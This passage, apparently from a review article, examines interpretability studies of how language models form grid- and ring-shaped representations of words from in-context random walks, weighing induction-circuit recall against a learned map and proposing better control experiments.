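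Arditi acknowledges that the mixing model greatly simplifies a real transformer. A real attention head passes the previous token's vector through a matrix that keeps only part of it, and the network has many heads, MLP layers and rounds of mixing. Arditi also limits the claim to the 4 × 4 grid, where recalling pairs is enough to do well. Recall may not be enough for sequences with a hierarchical structure, which Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) study in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*.

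### Why the grid appears late

Arditi's account also doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of the list. The averaging procedure can't be the whole reason, because once the list is longer than the averaging window, later averages include no more occurrences of each word than earlier ones. The hidden states themselves must be changing.

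Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer an explanation. (Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original grid experiment.) They assume that a token attends to earlier occurrences of the same word, to occurrences of its graph neighbours, to all words alike and to the first token. These four types account for over 70% of the attention connections they measured in real models. Attention then averages over more and more positions as the list grows. They prove that the hidden state at position k differs from a fixed vector for its word by at most

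γ / √k

where γ is a constant for the layer. Halving this limit takes four times as much context.

Each additional layer repeats the averaging and further strengthens the smooth patterns. In the ring of 16 words, a second round of mixing would raise the share of the first two principal components from 37% to 51%.

Park and colleagues proposed that the model finds the right structure by minimising Dirichlet energy. Yang, Tanaka and Hu argue instead that the energy falls only because the averaging weakens patterns that differ sharply between neighbours. In Llama 3.1 8B, the energy of the two smoothest patterns rose across the layers while the overall energy fell. The total never reaches zero because the smooth patterns persist, although a model could easily reach zero by giving every word the same vector.

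The theory takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why tokens attend to their graph neighbours, and its main version omits residual connections. A gradually shrinking limit also doesn't explain the sudden rise in accuracy.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu tested one prediction of their theory by replacing 1% of the moves with jumps to a random word. With enough context, the model's predictions no longer included invalid moves. This fits the theory, but a copier that predicts each word's most frequent successors would also ignore rare jumps.

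### Using the map for another task

You can use a map to answer questions that you can't answer from a memory of word pairs, such as which word lies two steps below "apple". In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models could use the grid for more than continuing the walk. They call a representation inert in a given context if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

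Their first experiment used three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, and changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued with a valid word when the walk formed the start of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new reply. The geometry of the hidden states was about equally good in both cases, and if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message.

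The induction circuit is a natural explanation for the difference. When the model continues its own reply, the last token is the current grid word, so an induction head can match it with earlier occurrences. In the other condition, formatting tokens separate that word from the answer, so the simplest form of the circuit cannot make this match, although a usable map of the grid would still be available.

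In the second experiment, the prompt continued with examples of a rule that linked each word to another, such as the word two steps below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was about 40% for both the one-step and two-step rules. Choosing a random neighbour would have scored 33% on the one-step rule. When Lepori and colleagues instead listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%. The models could therefore often learn the rule, but they had trouble combining it with what they had learned from the walk.

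The grid was also less clear in the hidden states of the same words when they appeared in the examples. Lepori and colleagues see this as evidence that the models weren't using the learned structure there. But the grid would also be less clear if it came from mixing, since the words in the examples no longer follow random grid neighbours.

Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, 2025 reasoning models that newer models have since replaced, were better at applying rules to words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models that Lepori and colleagues tested were almost perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates.

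These failures make it less likely that the grid is a general-purpose map, but the model could still use it in a more limited way to make predictions during the walk itself.

### Evidence against pure recall

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 2 27B on a 6 × 6 grid and tested it on five-word walks that hadn't appeared in the prompt. After a long context, the model still favoured valid neighbours. Its scores for them hardly changed when the same walk had appeared once near the start. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't rely only on copying.

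The test shows that the model doesn't rely on copying whole five-word walks, but an induction circuit only needs pairs of words. A 6 × 6 grid has 120 possible moves, counting each direction separately, so a walk of 1,024 words makes each move about 8.5 times on average. The pairs in a "new" walk would usually have appeared before, so one extra repetition would make little difference.

They also measured how straight a path the hidden states follow from one token to the next. Across five context lengths, straightness in the middle layers correlated at 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbours. Both rise as the context grows, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. In tasks where the prompt gave example questions and answers, straightness didn't track the model's success.

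In one experiment in *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) arranged the same 16 words both on a grid and around a ring. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B lists built from 100-token stretches of walks on the two graphs. When the two were mixed evenly, the grid appeared in some principal components of the word averages and the ring in others. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that a circuit recording local transitions would produce a single blend of the two.

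But a blend could contain both graphs. Adding grid neighbours in some stretches and ring neighbours in others would strengthen patterns that vary smoothly over either graph. If the two arrangements are unrelated, the grid patterns will be nearly perpendicular to the ring patterns, so PCA could show them separately. Running Arditi's mixing model on the same lists would test this.

One of their measurements also conflicts with their interpretation. They report that the normalised Dirichlet energy rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 in a long one as the ring became visible. By their definition, a better match to the graph should lower the energy.

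Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They paired a 1,400-token walk on the grid with one on the ring, both ending at the same word, and copied the final token's hidden state from the grid run into the ring run. They then measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours towards grid neighbours, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete transfer.

| Layer after which they copied the state | Transfer of the preference |
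|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 |
| 26 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.99 |

High values in late layers are almost inevitable, because copying the final token's state after the last layer would transfer the whole prediction, whatever mechanism had produced it.

The copied states also raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared beside the final word in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect involves more than replaying transitions. But the copied states came from the grid run, where the model had seen each of those pairs about 29 times, so they could contain the words that induction heads had recalled there.

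Their steering experiment is better evidence. They subtracted the average hidden state in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts, then added the resulting vector to the final token's state in new ring prompts. At the highest strength tested, this recovered 0.449 of the difference in preference. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed from shuffled labels recovered −0.006. Subtracting the vector pushed the preference the other way.

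Since the same vector works in many prompts, it can't contain the successors of one particular word. But it could partly reflect word frequency if words kept their places on the grid across prompts. A random walk visits the grid's four inner words twice as often as its corners, while it visits all the words on a ring equally often. A preference for the inner words would also favour grid neighbours. The vector also raised the scores of particular grid neighbours much less when the ring prompt hadn't shown them beside the final word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that recall and a broader representation of the graph work together.

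### Important features can be faint

A graph can also fail to show structure that a model does use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*) trained small networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs, each as a yes-or-no output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the number of 1s among four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

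The imbalance strongly affects which items are neighbours. Suppose the other 45% of the variance is noise, spread evenly over 45 coordinates. An item will almost always be closer to one with the same easy value than to one with a different value. Among items with the same easy value, those that also match on the hard feature will be closer than those that don't in only about 80% of comparisons. A researcher comparing label overlaps could wrongly conclude that the network depends less on the hard feature.

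Comparisons between networks can mislead for the same reason. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that computed the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Networks can also compute a complicated feature in more ways, so its variance may be spread over several patterns. But the simplest feature is not always the strongest. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In transformers that output several features in sequence, those output earlier generally had more variance.

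Park and colleagues found a related mismatch in Llama when they arranged the days of the week in a new order around a ring. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, so a plot of the first two would have missed it. Yet the model's predictions followed the new order well once the context was long enough.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) use an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, to show that a system can compute something systematically without any easily readable representation of it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted version of the correct intermediate result, but the pattern of encrypted values is designed to reveal nothing about that result. Lampinen and colleagues note that such calculation is usually too slow to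 be practical, which may be one reason why neural networks tend to use simpler formats.

Causal experiments can show that a feature matters even when it accounts for little of the variance. In the 2024 study, the researchers subtracted a network's average response when a feature was absent from its average response when the feature was present. Adding or subtracting multiples of this difference could reverse every answer about that feature without changing the answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change because it accounted for less of the variance.

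Researchers often use PCA, clustering or regression to decide where to intervene, so they may never test features that show up only weakly in these analyses. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also hide the contribution of another.

### Changing the map itself

Removing attention heads or copying whole hidden states affects much more than the grid. Two other experiments targeted the grid directly.

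Park and colleagues tried to move the current word to another place on the map by changing only the first two principal components of the last token's hidden state to match the average for a target word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the target 57% of the time, or 68% if they changed three components. The rate was 17% without a real change and 16% with a random vector. They conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

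Ransome instead removed the map. Ten walks with the same arrangement of words produced slightly different planes, so Ransome combined them into three directions that captured 93.3% of the variation among the planes. Removing these directions lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. With 32 heads of the circuit already disabled, removing the directions lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%, which is close to chance. Ransome interprets this to mean that the geometry is part of how these heads contribute to the task, not just a byproduct.

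Both results show that the model depends on the directions in which the grid appears, but not that it depends on how the words are arranged along them. Each word has its own position along these directions, so they also help identify it. Moving "apple" to the position of "sand" may simply make the model treat the current word as "sand", and an induction head could then look up what followed "sand" earlier. Removing the directions could likewise make the words harder to tell apart.

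The random controls are also too weak to settle this. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1% of the variance on average, so removing them should hardly matter. A better control would use directions that have similar variance and distinguish the words equally well, but don't arrange the words in a grid. If changing those directions had the same effect, the grid arrangement would be unimportant.

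Another useful test would leave out one connection, so that the walk never moves between two neighbours on the grid, such as "apple" and "bird". The model then can't recall the pair. Using only the moves in the walk, the shortest route from "apple" to "bird" takes three steps around a square, while the word diagonally opposite "apple" in that square is two steps away. After "apple", a model that uses positions on the grid should therefore give "bird" a higher probability than the diagonal word, whereas a model that relies on the observed moves should not.

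Researchers could then remove the directions that contain the grid. If this eliminated the preference for "bird" but removing the matched control directions did not, they would have good evidence that the model uses the arrangement.
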